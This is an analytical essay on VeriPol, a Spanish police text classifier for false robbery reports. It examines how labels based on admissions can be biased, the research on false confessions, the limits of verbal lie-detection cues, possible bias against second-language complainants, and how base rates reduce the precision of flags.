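However, the insurance words could still reflect one kind of selection. Detectives also know about the insurance motive, and if they are more likely to question people who mention a policy, they will obtain more admissions from them. The insurance words will then become more common in the "false" class even if liars use them no more often than truthful people do.

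Both explanations may be partly right, and the published weights cannot show how much each contributes. One test would be to collect robberies that the police proved by luck, without using the victim's account, such as when a phone turned up in a search for something else or a robber confessed to a string of old robberies. Some of these victims would have had no witness, no injury and no view of the robber. If VeriPol gave their reports low scores, it would be detecting something about lying, whereas high scores would mean it was detecting weak evidence.

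A more expensive test would take a random sample of new complaints and investigate them all equally thoroughly, whether or not an officer found them suspicious. Many would remain unresolved, but which ones were resolved would no longer depend on whom the police chose to doubt. Neither test appears in the published work on VeriPol.

### Lies that fooled the police

A report was labelled "false" only if an officer became suspicious and investigated, and normally only if the complainant also admitted lying. If a complainant lied convincingly and nobody called him back, his report stayed among the unsolved cases. The labelling officer could not have found it by reading more carefully, because a lie that convinced experienced officers would probably have convinced him too. Martínez Garay and her colleagues warn that VeriPol may be unable to detect this kind of lie because it had no examples to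 learn from.

VeriPol's sensitivity of 92.7% is the share of false reports exposed by police that it flags. How far this figure applies to undetected lies depends on why the police missed them. In 2015, the share of robbery reports that police identified as false ranged from 0% to 20% across Spanish urban areas. Where detectives had no time to check, the lies they missed may have looked much like those caught elsewhere, and VeriPol could plausibly flag them. It is much less likely to flag a lie that succeeded because the complainant described an attacker in detail.

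The officers' suspicions may also have affected the text. Martínez Garay and her colleagues point out that an officer's impression of a complainant can influence, even unconsciously, how he writes the complaint. An officer who doubts the story might carefully record everything the complainant could not remember, and the same doubt might lead to a second interview and an admission. The model would then find a link between negative sentences and falsity that came from the officer's opinion. The police told the Valencia team that they knew about this problem and that it was one reason VeriPol's result never decides a case.

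### A true report that became "false"

An admission can fail as proof that a report is false, even though the complainant knows what happened and has little to gain by confessing to a lie. *An Unbelievable Story of Rape* (Armstrong and Miller, 2015), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Marshall Project, reconstructs one such case from Lynnwood, Washington. Its sources included court records and two reviews of the police's conduct, according to The Marshall Project's *How We Reported an Unbelievable Story of Rape* (2015).

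In August 2008 an 18-year-old woman, whom the reporters call Marie, told police that a man with a knife had tied her up and raped her in her flat. She could say little about him because he had blindfolded her. A medical examination found marks on both wrists. But her former foster mother phoned the police to say she doubted the story, and Marie gave inconsistent accounts of whether she had phoned a friend before or after freeing her hands. The detective in charge, who had worked on only one or two rape cases before, decided she was lying.

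Three days after her report, he and a colleague took her to the police station and told her that her story did not match the evidence. She first wrote that she had dreamed the rape. They pressed her, and she signed a second statement saying she had made it up. Four days later she came back, said the rape was real and asked for a lie-detector test. A detective warned her that if she failed it, she would go to jail and he would recommend ending her housing support, and she backed down. The police charged her with false reporting, and in March 2009 she accepted a deal that included supervised probation, counselling and $500 in costs.

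In 2011, detectives in Colorado arrested Marc O'Leary for a series of rapes and found photographs of Marie on his hard drive, including one with her learner's permit on her chest. He pleaded guilty to raping her. A sergeant from another police force who reviewed the case described "the victim being coerced into admitting that she lied". Lynnwood refunded the $500 and later paid her $150,000 to settle a lawsuit.

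Under the rule that an admission makes a report false, Marie's report would have counted as "false", with a signed statement to support that label. The label would have remained if O'Leary had not kept photographs. Few street robbers leave such evidence, and once the police close a case as invented, they have no reason to look for any.

The case does not show how often this happens. Marie was a teenager who had grown up in foster care, she was reporting a rape, and the detectives threatened her with jail and the loss of her home. Someone in Spain who reports a stolen phone will normally face much less pressure. The Spanish police told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that they train officers who use VeriPol to be polite in second interviews and to remember that the complainant may be innocent. But that training came after the launch, so it is not evidence of how officers obtained the admissions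 behind the 2015 labels.

### What research on false confessions adds

Psychologists have mostly studied confessions by crime suspects, but a complainant becomes a suspect as soon as the police accuse them of inventing a crime. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and distinguishes three types of false confession. People who make a voluntary false confession do so without police pressure, for instance to protect someone else. People who make a compliant one know they are innocent but confess to escape the situation or gain a promised benefit. People who make an internalised one come to believe, at least for a while, that they are guilty. Marie's signed admission looks compliant, although at one point she also told the detectives that the rape might have happened and that she had blacked it out.

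Her case also followed a pattern that the review describes. People correctly tell lies from truth only 54% of the time on average, and training and experience do little to improve this. Yet investigators usually begin an interrogation after deciding that the person is lying. In a 2003 experiment by Kassin and others, interrogators who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder. Their questioning made suspects sound defensive, and people who later listened to the recordings judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

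False evidence adds to the danger. In a laboratory study, researchers accused participants of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None had pressed it, but 48% signed a confession, and the figure rose to 94% when another person claimed to have seen them do it. This result applies only partly to robbery reports. A participant may wonder whether his finger slipped, but a man robbed of his phone the night before is unlikely to doubt that it happened. He might still withdraw a true complaint to be allowed to go home.

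Long questioning is another risk factor, but it probably matters less here. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, while the average was 16.3 hours in proven false confessions where the length was recorded. A second interview about a stolen phone is unlikely to last nearly that long. However, Marie signed her false admission on the same afternoon the detectives confronted her, so a false admission does not require days of questioning.

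Kassin and colleagues explain that no precise rate of false confessions can be calculated. In the US National Registry of Exonerations, 13% of the wrongly convicted people had confessed, but this is a share of known miscarriages of justice, not of all confessions. Most complainants who admit inventing a robbery are probably telling the truth. But if 5% of the admissions in VeriPol's corpus were false (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 29 of the 588 "false" reports would come from real victims. That would barely change the measured accuracy, but the model's training examples of lying would include reports from victims whom the police had wrongly doubted.

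### Better standards for calling a report false

Researchers who study false confessions do not accept a suspect's retraction as proof that the confession was false. Kassin and colleagues cite four kinds of proof from a study of 125 cases: the supposed crime never happened, the confessor could not physically have committed it, the police caught the real offender, or forensic tests cleared the confessor. All four require evidence from outside the interview. By the same standard, a complainant's admission that a report was false would not be enough to label it false.

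Police do sometimes have such evidence. WTVR's *Multiple sex crimes reported at VCU deemed false, police find* (2024) covers a reported assault at a university library in Richmond, Virginia. Campus police first reviewed video footage and found nothing to support the report, then interviewed the person, who admitted inventing it. The person also admitted making up other reports. The footage provided a check on the library report that did not depend on the interview, although footage that fails to show an assault is weaker proof than footage that shows the complainant somewhere else.

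American figures on rape reports show how much the result depends on the standard. ProPublica reports that police classify around 5% of rape cases as "unfounded", or baseless, and that researchers who apply strict criteria to police records also find single-digit rates. "Unfounded" is a looser category than "false" as defined here, because a report can be baseless without being a lie. Between 2008 and 2012, Lynnwood's police classified 10 of 47 rape reports (21.3%) as unfounded, against an average of 4.3% for forces serving populations of similar size. Marie's report was one of the ten, and after her case the department began to require "definitive proof" of lying before investigators could doubt a rape report.

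A corpus for training a false-report classifier could record whether each label rests on an admission alone, an admission backed by other evidence, or other evidence alone. Developers could then measure sensitivity for each group. If the classifier flagged a much larger share of the reports with only an admission than of those with other evidence, it might have learned which complainants give in under questioning. VeriPol's developers published one sensitivity figure for all 588 "false" reports.

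## Whether the wording of a report reveals a lie

Better labels would help a false-report classifier only if people who invent a robbery describe it differently from people who were robbed. Psychologists use the term "verbal cue" for a feature of wording or content that may differ between invented and true accounts. The Undeutsch hypothesis is that invented accounts differ from accounts of real events in both form and content (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023, *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*). Researchers have used computers to look for such differences since 1974.

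### Why lying might change the wording

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews the theories that predict particular cues. Four of them apply readily to robbery reports.

| Theory | Reasoning | What it predicts for an invented robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load | Making up a story and keeping it consistent takes effort | A shorter and simpler account |
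| Reality monitoring | Memories of real events come from the senses, while invented ones come from thought | Fewer sights, sounds, places and times |
| Verifiability | Liars avoid details that somebody could check | No named witness, camera or receipt |
| Distancing | Liars want to separate themselves from the lie | Fewer uses of "I" and "my", more of "he" and "they" |

VeriPol's weights fit the first three theories fairly well. Short sentences raise the score for falsity, while words for a struggle, the attacker's appearance or a witness lower it. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a more detailed report is generally more likely to be honest. But the weights can't confirm the theories, because a model that had only learned to recognise robberies the police could solve would have similar ones.

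The theories are also flexible enough to fit opposite findings. Velutharambath and colleagues list frequent negations as a sign of lying, but Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, list infrequent ones. Some studies find more negative emotion in lies, while others, including work on fake reviews, find more positive emotion.

A typical false robbery report may also require little invention, because the phone and the place are often real. If the complainant has been robbed before, he can describe that robbery, including the attacker's voice and the smell of his jacket. The theory about imagined events makes no clear prediction about a lie assembled from real memories.

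### How large the differences are

*Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) combined 44 studies, covering 79 cues, in which computer programs counted words in truthful and deceptive statements. Liars used fewer words about the senses, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and showed more signs of mental load. They did not sound less certain than truthful people, although many people would expect them to.

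The average difference was small, and it varied with the type of event, the writer's motivation and other circumstances. Hauch concluded that computer programs were "far from being applied in real life deception detection contexts". *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of this work, also describes the overall effect as small. It was published three years before Spain's police launched VeriPol nationally.

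Researchers often express the size of such a difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, give a g of 0.26 for single cues in earlier computer-counted work. They convert it to accuracy with the formula

accuracy = Φ(g / 2)

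where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The formula assumes equal numbers of true and deceptive statements and a cut-off halfway between the two averages. A g of 0.26 then gives an accuracy of 55.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The presence of checkable details does a little better, with a g of 0.49 and an accuracy of 59.7%.

Many weak cues can combine to give high accuracy. If n cues are independent and each has a g of 0.26, their combined g is 0.26 × √n. By this rough calculation, 25 such cues would give an accuracy of about 74%, and about 110 would give VeriPol's 91.5%. VeriPol uses more than 110 variables, so its accuracy is possible by this calculation. However, the variables are far from independent, and overlapping cues add much less to accuracy than independent ones. Some words enter the model in two versions, and a victim who mentions the robber's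 beard is also more likely to mention his hair.

The published effects may also be overestimates. In a study with 40 truthful and 40 deceptive statements, a difference has to reach a g of about 0.45 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.26, only studies that overestimate it by chance will find a significant difference, and journals are more likely to publish those studies.

Programs that combine cues detect lies more accurately than any single cue does. The 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 models tested on 97 data sets and found an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half of the statements are lies. Methods in which people score the content by hand average about 70%, and interviews designed to increase the speaker's mental load average about 71%. Because these different methods are similarly accurate, the researchers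 suspect that accuracy has an upper limit of 70% to 75%.

VeriPol's 91.5% accuracy is unusually high, although many individual models in the meta-analysis also scored above its average. The meta-analysis predicts 77% for studies whose labels rest on a plausible substitute for the truth, such as a court's decision, and VeriPol's labels are probably closest to this category. Either Spanish robbery reports contain exceptionally strong cues, or something about the corpus or the test made VeriPol's task easier.

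More complex software has helped little. Transformers (neural networks that take account of a word's context) were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical methods such as logistic regression. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than the older methods, perhaps because most researchers gave them instructions without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these results don't cover the much stronger models released since.

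### Accuracy on a new kind of text

Most of these figures come from models trained and tested on the same collection of texts. In a 2023 experiment, Loconte and colleagues tested how a language model called FLAN-T5 performs when the kind of statement changes. They used three English collections in which people had written truthful or deceptive opinions, memories and plans. They first trained the model on each collection and tested it on held-out texts from the same one, then trained it on two collections and tested it on the third. The larger of the two versions they tested gave the following results.

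| Statements in the test | Accuracy after training on the same kind | Accuracy after training on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% |

When the training data included all three kinds of statement, accuracy was 79.3%. The model could therefore learn several sets of cues at once, but it did not learn a general sign of lying that worked on a kind of statement missing from its training data.

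The same cue can indicate honesty in one kind of statement and lying in another. Truthful people used more concrete words than liars when they described their plans or memories, but liars used more when they gave opinions. This may be because people who really hold a view on a subject such as abortion discuss principles, while people who are pretending fall back on examples. A model that learned from memories to treat concrete words as a sign of honesty would therefore tend to misjudge opinions.

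This experiment limits what can be concluded from the VeriPol developers' results on other people's data. The developers retrained the model on each collection of opinions and reviews, and took its high accuracy as evidence that the method was robust. The results suggest that the procedure can find differences between two groups of texts in many settings. They do not show that the words that indicate a false robbery report also indicate a fake hotel review, or that the trained model would work on reports of burglary or fraud.

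The genuine hotel reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, while the fake ones came from paid writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A classifier can therefore partly separate the two groups by recognising which website's writers produced each review. Loconte and colleagues warn in their 2026 meta-analysis that this difference in sources may exaggerate accuracy, and about a quarter of the research reports they reviewed used these data. VeriPol's method reached 97.5% accuracy on these reviews.

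In the meta-analysis, testing on a different data set reduced predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points compared with cross-validation, a much smaller average loss than the 2023 experiment found. The two results are compatible, because "different data" can mean another set of hotel reviews or a completely different kind of lie. The meta-analysis also mostly compares different models, not the same model tested both ways. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on independent data, and they may have been more willing to do so when they expected good results.

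How much accuracy VeriPol would lose on new reports would depend on how they differed from the ones it was trained on. Robbery reports from another year would resemble the training reports more closely than memories resemble opinions, so a drop to 50% accuracy would be surprising. A large drop would be more likely with reports from another country, in another language or about another crime.

### When the usual cues disappear

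Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that many successful lie detectors relied on accidental features of how researchers had collected the texts. To test this, they built three new collections, two in German and one in English, with 2,803 texts in total. They counted a text as deceptive if its writer didn't believe what it argued, whether or not it was correct. Someone who wrongly thinks that camels store water in their humps is honest when he argues that they do and deceptive when he argues that they store fat.

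For the two later collections, each participant saw ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave a reason. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

None of the usual linguistic cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Some did in four older English collections, but the correlations were weak and inconsistent. For example, a varied vocabulary, which in theory is associated with honesty, was more common in lies in three of the four.

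Word-based classifiers, language models trained for the task, and general language models given only instructions all performed close to chance on the new collections. On one older collection of opinions, the trained models scored 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. The holdout tests used topics absent from training, so the models could not succeed by memorising what liars said about those topics.

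Another weakness of general language models was that they called most texts truthful. When instructed to reason step by step, smaller models had the opposite bias and called too many texts deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were not much more accurate. Their explanations often relied on whether a claim was factually correct, which in this task had nothing to do with whether the writer was lying. Today's models are far more capable and might notice contradictions or implausible details that these models missed, but they can't use cues that the text doesn't contain.

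These results are limited evidence against VeriPol. An argument about camels does not describe an event, so a liar has no sights, sounds or witnesses to leave out. Arguing for a view one does not hold is also an ordinary skill that people practise in school debates. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that persuasive writing may hide deception for this reason, and they do not claim that the result extends to lies with serious consequences.

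Defenders of VeriPol could argue that a complainant who fears a fine or a refused insurance claim may give more away than a volunteer who is paid a few euros to lie in an experiment. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues emphasise that they trained VeriPol on real documents, while most earlier research used texts written for an experiment.

However, cues found in real lies do not always hold up on new cases. In 2012, Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied people who made public appeals for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language together predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. When ten Brinke later tested these cues on new appeals, they did no better than chance overall, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. Two of the four cues were facial, so the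 result is only partly about wording, but it shows that an accuracy close to VeriPol's can fall to chance on new cases of the same kind, even when the stakes are very high.

### Other languages and cultures

English accounts for 82% of the research reports in the 2026 meta-analysis, but VeriPol works in Spanish. To see how well detection carries over between languages, Papantoniou and colleagues trained six language models on about 27,000 English texts from ten collections, then tested them on texts in English, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Romanian. The Spanish texts came from Spain and Mexico.

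The trained models did better than models that had only received instructions, by a large margin in English and Dutch and a smaller one in the other languages. Some of what a model learns from English lies therefore seems to help in other languages, but less than in English. Models adapted to a particular language did not solve the problem. In one test, a Romanian model given no examples was right 50.2% of the time.

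The researchers also asked a language model to write truthful and deceptive texts. The deceptive texts contained the signs that the theories predict, such as vague words and simpler sentences. These signs were generally stronger than in texts by people and varied little from one culture to another. In the original human texts, only two small collections of reviews contained any sign of at least moderate strength. The model apparently reproduced common expectations about how liars write, which are a poor guide to how people write when they lie.

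### Whose words the program analyses

The participants in these experiments wrote their own texts or spoke words that researchers transcribed. In a Spanish police station, an officer asks questions and writes up the answers. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues mention this difference but say that the patterns in robbery reports resemble those in fake reviews. This resemblance gives some support to the idea that signs of lying remain after the officer's rewriting, but the comparison is loose, since many kinds of text could differ in their level of detail.

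Some cues to lying are probably lost when an officer writes down the complainant's account. A complainant may say "I saw his knife", but an officer writing in the third person will record that the complainant saw it. The police then cannot tell from counts of "I" and "my" whether the complainant was distancing himself from the story. The length and structure of the sentences also depend largely on the officer.

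Facts are more likely than the complainant's wording to make it into the officer's report. If a friend saw the robbery, a careful officer will record that, whatever the officer's writing style. But when a report does not describe the robber, the complainant may not have seen him, or the officer may not have asked or may have left out the answer. The program cannot distinguish these cases.

VeriPol's published weights show how much an officer's choice of words could matter. The model scores some words only as present or absent, and among these "to report" has a weight of 0.4300 and "to extract" 0.4155. If a complaint would otherwise score 50%, an officer who writes that the complainant "reports" a robbery in which the attacker "extracted" a knife raises the score to 70%. If a colleague recorded the same story using verbs that the model ignores, the score would stay at 50%.

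An officer's questions can have a similar effect. The model gives a weight of 28.6 to the share of a report's words that are negations. An officer who asks whether the complainant saw the man's face, noticed an accent or remembers his shoes may record "no" six times in a 300-word report. Six extra negations would raise the score from 50% to about 64% if nothing else changed. Thorough questioning could therefore raise the score of an honest victim who noticed little because the attack was quick.

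### How an officer's doubt could become a score

An officer may ask more questions because he already doubts the story, perhaps for poor reasons. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A complainant who is confused, drunk or struggling with the language can easily seem incompetent without lying.

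An officer's doubts about a complainant can affect both the wording of a training report and its label, so the model may learn to associate reports full of gaps with lying. If another officer later doubts another complainant and writes a similar report, the model would then score it as likely to be false.

An investigator who sees the high score may take it as independent confirmation of his colleague's suspicion. Suppose that 20% of complaints at a station are false and that officers doubt false complaints twice as often as true ones. A doubted complaint then has a one-in-three chance of being false. If the score only reflects the officer's doubt but the investigator counts it as separate evidence of the same strength, he will wrongly put the chance at one in two.

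Nobody has measured how much of VeriPol's score comes from officers' doubts. Officers who doubt a story may not say so in the report, and saying so might not raise the score. The word "doubt" has a negative weight in the model, probably because victims say they would recognise the robber "without any doubt".

The officers' doubts may also be partly justified. If experienced officers notice real signs of lying, such as a change in the story between two questions, a model that detects their suspicion in the text will be useful to a colleague who never met the complainant. But then the score depends on the skill of the officer who took the complaint. A score of 80% would be more reliable for a report taken by a good interviewer than for one taken by a careless interviewer, but VeriPol shows the investigator only the percentage.

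An experiment could separate the complainant's effect on a report's wording from the officer's. Researchers would record interviews with the complainants' permission, have two officers independently write a report from each recording, and score both reports with the classifier. If the two scores often differed by 20 points, much of the score would depend on which officer wrote the report. To test the effect of an officer's doubt, the researchers could tell one officer in each pair that a colleague found the complainant suspicious. The same design would work for reports drafted by AI.

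### Differences between groups of complainants

An officer can also influence the score through his questions and wording when he has no suspicions, and this probably affects some complainants more than others. People who report a crime in a second language are the clearest case. Speaking a second language adds to mental load, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which it made truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, so that they resembled lies. A tourist who knows the Spanish for "knife" but not for "stubble" or "hooded top" will describe the man who robbed her in less detail, and VeriPol would tend to give a higher score to a report with less detail about the attacker.

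People from different cultures may also lie in different ways. In studies reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues, liars from individualist cultures say "I" less often than truthful people do, while liars from collectivist cultures say it more often. Norms about how much detail is polite or necessary also vary. A model trained mostly on reports from one group could therefore misclassify reports from another, even if both groups lie equally often.

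The officer may not correct the problem. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) compares studies in which people judged speakers from their own culture and from others. In every study, accuracy was slightly better than chance within a culture and fell to chance across cultures. Anxiety and awkwardness caused by a language barrier can also distort judgments, according to the paper. An officer's doubts are therefore likely to be less reliable about a foreign complainant than about a local one, but they could affect the text in the same way in both cases.

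An interpreter who translates a complaint into Spanish also affects its wording, because he or she chooses between words such as "push" and "shove" and may summarise a long answer. VeriPol counts the word "shove". The same issue arises in Spanish regions with their own language, such as Galicia, where a complainant may speak Galician to an officer who writes the report in Spanish. The effect is probably smaller there, because both people usually speak both languages well.

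Having officers write the reports may protect less educated complainants from one source of error but expose them to another. The officer's standard style hides spelling mistakes and informal grammar, which a classifier working on the complainant's own writing might mistake for signs of a lie. But someone who finds formal interviews difficult may answer in a few words, while a person with a large vocabulary may describe an attacker precisely.

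Some words in the model refer directly to groups. For "Chinese", the model uses a yes-or-no variable and a ratio, both of which lower the score. The yes-or-no variable alone can lower it by up to 9 percentage points. If the ratio is the word's share of the report, a single mention in a 400-word report can lower the score by up to about 12 percentage points combined.

The word has the same effect whether it describes the complainant, the robber or the shop where the robbery took place. It might make honest Chinese shopkeepers' reports look more credible, but it would do the same for a report from someone who invented a Chinese attacker. In either case, the model would be using an association in 1,122 reports from 2015 to judge an individual's credibility.

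VeriPol's developers published no results by nationality, first language, education or any other characteristic. The overall false-positive rate was 9.7%, but the rate could differ widely between groups. If a tenth of true reports came from people with limited Spanish and VeriPol wrongly flagged 25% of those reports, the rate for everyone else would be 8%.

The original corpus is probably too small to show whether the classifier wrongly flags second-language speakers more often. If the same tenth of its 534 true reports came from such speakers, a 9.7% error rate would mean about five wrong flags in 53 reports. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4% to 20%, so the test could easily miss an error rate twice the average. The developers also worked with anonymised reports, so the police would have to supply the complainants' nationality and language from the original files. A useful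 test would need several hundred confirmed robberies from each group, with a record of whether an interpreter was present.

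## Base rates and what a flag means

Even if VeriPol made errors at the same rate for every group of complainants, an investigator would still need to know the base rate, the share of incoming reports that are false, to work out how likely a flagged complainant is to be lying. In VeriPol's balanced corpus, 52% of the reports were false, and 545 of the 597 flagged reports were false, a precision of 91%. Nobody has shown that anything close to 52% of the reports Spanish police stations receive are false.

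### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a station receives N reports and a share b of them are false. The classifier flags a share s of the false reports (its sensitivity) and a share f of the true ones (its false-positive rate). Then

correct flags = N × b × s

wrong flags = N × (1 − b) × f

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

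precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that a false report is flagged into the probability that a flagged report is false. In the test on 1,122 reports, s was 0.927 and f was 0.097. If those rates also held in police stations, the formula would give the following results.

| Base rate | Origin of the figure | Share of reports flagged | Precision |
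|---|---|---|---|
| 2.38% | Lowest yearly police figure, 2014–2022 | 11.7% | 19% |
| 3.98% | Official figure for 2015 | 13.0% | 28% |
| 9.5% | Point at which half of all flags are wrong | 17.6% | 50% |
| 20% | Highest share found in any urban area in 2015 | 26.3% | 70% |
| 57.68% | The developers' upper estimate | 57.6% | 93% |

The software is the same in every row, but at the official base rate most of the complainants it flags are robbery victims, while at the developers' estimate nearly all of them filed false reports. VeriPol processed 49,702 complaints in 2019. At the official rate of 3.98%, about 1,980 of these would be false, and VeriPol would flag about 1,830 of them along with 4,650 true reports. At the developers' estimate of 57.68%, it would flag about 26,570 false reports and 2,050 true ones.

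A flag multiplies the odds that a report is false by s / f, which is about 9.5. At the official base rate, the odds are roughly 1 to 24 before the flag and 9.5 to 24 after it. An investigator who called back only flagged complainants would find lies seven times as often as one who picked complainants at random. But the starting odds are so low that a flagged complainant is still more likely to be honest than lying.

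Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, consider a psychological test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. If 3.98% of reports are false, an officer who believed all 49,702 complainants would make about 1,980 errors, while one who relied on VeriPol would make about 4,790. VeriPol makes fewer errors than the officer who believes everyone only when more than 9.5% of reports are false. This standard is a little unfair to a tool that only suggests whom to call back, because it counts a missed lie and a wrongly doubted victim as equally bad.

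According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake a sign's sensitivity for its precision. An investigator who made this mistake would read VeriPol's 93% sensitivity as a 93% chance that a flagged person is lying. Many later experiments also found that people neglect base rates, and in some, people used a base rate only when the experimenter supplied one. VeriPol's screen showed a percentage but no base rate.

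### What the percentage on the screen means

The base rate affects the percentage as well as the flag. VeriPol was trained on a corpus in which 52% of reports were false, so its percentages apply to a setting where slightly more than half of all reports are false. Adapting a score to a real police station means converting it to odds, dividing by the odds of a false report in the corpus (588 to 534), and multiplying by those odds at the station.

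| VeriPol's score | Corrected, base rate 3.98% | Corrected, base rate 20% | Corrected, base rate 57.68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 80% | 13% | 48% | 83% |
| 95% | 42% | 81% | 96% |
| 99% | 79% | 96% | 99% |

These corrections assume that the scores were accurate probabilities within the corpus. If they were, then at the official base rate, a complainant whose report scored 80% would probably be telling the truth.

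The mathematicians on Martínez Garay's team defend the use of a balanced corpus, because a model needs enough examples of the rarer class to learn from. But a developer who balances the training data has to correct the model's probabilities afterwards, and the 2018 paper describes no such correction.

### The argument for 57%

The official 3.98% leaves out undetected false reports, so the real share is probably higher. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues had good reason to suspect that it was much higher. So many robbery cases are unsolved that many invented robberies could be among them. Some urban areas found no false reports in 2015, probably because the police there did not look very hard.

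To estimate the real share, the developers took the department that had exposed the most false robbery reports in 2015. It had proved 154 false, or 57.68% of its total. The developers assumed that false reports are evenly distributed across the country, which gave a rough national estimate of 57%. If that is right, the police were catching only one false report in 14, and about two-thirds of Spain's unsolved robberies never happened.

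The unsolved cases may include undetected lies, but they are not evidence of them. Martínez Garay and her colleagues point out that the police may be unable to solve many robberies. Taken alone, the developers' figures are compatible with any share of false reports between about 4% and 85%. AlgorithmWatch called the developers' logic questionable, but on this point the developers wrote only that the real percentage "could be much higher", which is correct.

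The department's record is a weak basis for a national figure. If 154 reports were 57.68% of its total, it had 267, less than 1% of the robbery reports that the National Police recorded that year. The developers also chose it because it had exposed the most lies, so it was bound to be unusual. At the national rate, a department of that size would find about 11 false reports, so chance cannot explain 154. Better detective work might explain it, but so might a local run of insurance fraud. The officers may also have pressed complainants harder than officers elsewhere did, in which case some of the admissions could be false.

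The department may also have handled an unusual selection of cases. The developers' map shows no urban area with more than about 20% false reports, and an urban area can contain several departments (Málaga had six in the 2017 trial). The area around this department must therefore have had at least 770 robbery reports, most of them handled by colleagues who found a much smaller share to be false. Those colleagues may have missed hundreds of false reports, or they may have passed their doubtful cases to this department because it was good at exposing lies. If they passed them on, 57.68% would be a poor estimate of the share of false reports even in the department's own city.

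The assumption of an even distribution fails because the share of reports that are false also depends on how many real crimes people report. Suppose that two towns of the same size each produce 100 false robbery reports a year, but one has 100 genuine reports and the other has 900. False reports then make up 50% of the total in the first town and 10% in the second, although the inhabitants are equally dishonest. The developers' experts held that citizens behave alike across Spain, which at most supports assuming a similar number of false reports per inhabitant, not a similar share of false reports in each place.

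Police figures that Martínez Garay's team obtained put the detected share between 2.38% and 5.03% in every year from 2014 to 2022. For 2015 they give 5.03%, while the other source gives 3.98%, and neither explains the difference. The real base rate is unknown. It is very likely above 5%, since the police must miss some lies, but nothing published gives good reason to believe it is above 50%.

### False reports of other crimes

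Most research on false reports concerns rape, where the rate also depends on who decides whether a report is false and what standard they use. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues cite work by Lisak and others that found a low percentage of false allegations of sexual assault. American police classify about 5% of rape reports as "unfounded", which is a looser category than "false".

In Lynnwood, where detectives disbelieved Marie, the share was 21.3%. With VeriPol's error rates, about 72% of a rape-report classifier's flags would be correct if 21.3% of reports were false, but only about 33% would be correct if 5% were false. A force that is too quick to disbelieve people records true reports as false, then mistakenly concludes from the inflated rate that its classifier's flags are trustworthy.

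### What a stricter threshold can achieve

When a test looks for something very rare, no threshold gives a good result. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of polygraph screening for US government employees, gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs supports. With a threshold that catches 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. With a much stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass, so the test is almost useless for finding spies even though it classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly.

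False robbery reports are at least 40 times as common as spies in that example, so a stricter threshold would help VeriPol more than it would help there. The developers published no error rates for thresholds other than 50%, but their area under the curve of 0.97 allows a rough estimate. If the scores of true and false reports can be rescaled to form two bell curves of equal width, that area determines the sensitivity at each false-positive rate. Under this assumption, the sensitivity at the published false-positive rate would be 92%, close to the 93% in the test. The estimates below use the same assumption for 49,702 reports at a base rate of 3.98%, with the published result in the first row.

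| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 93% | 1,830 | 4,650 | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 1,690 | 2,390 | 41% |
| 2% | 74% | 1,470 | 950 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 55% | 1,090 | 240 | 82% |

From the first row to the third, VeriPol's correct flags fall by a fifth and its wrong flags by four-fifths. A threshold of 50% was therefore a poor choice for police work if the base rate is near the official figure. All of these estimates are too favourable if VeriPol was less accurate in police stations than in its test.

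Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues recommended that officers adjust the threshold based on their experience. A cautious officer could raise it to protect victims, but an officer who believed that 57% of complainants lie would have little reason to do so. The same complaint could also count as suspicious in one station and not in another.

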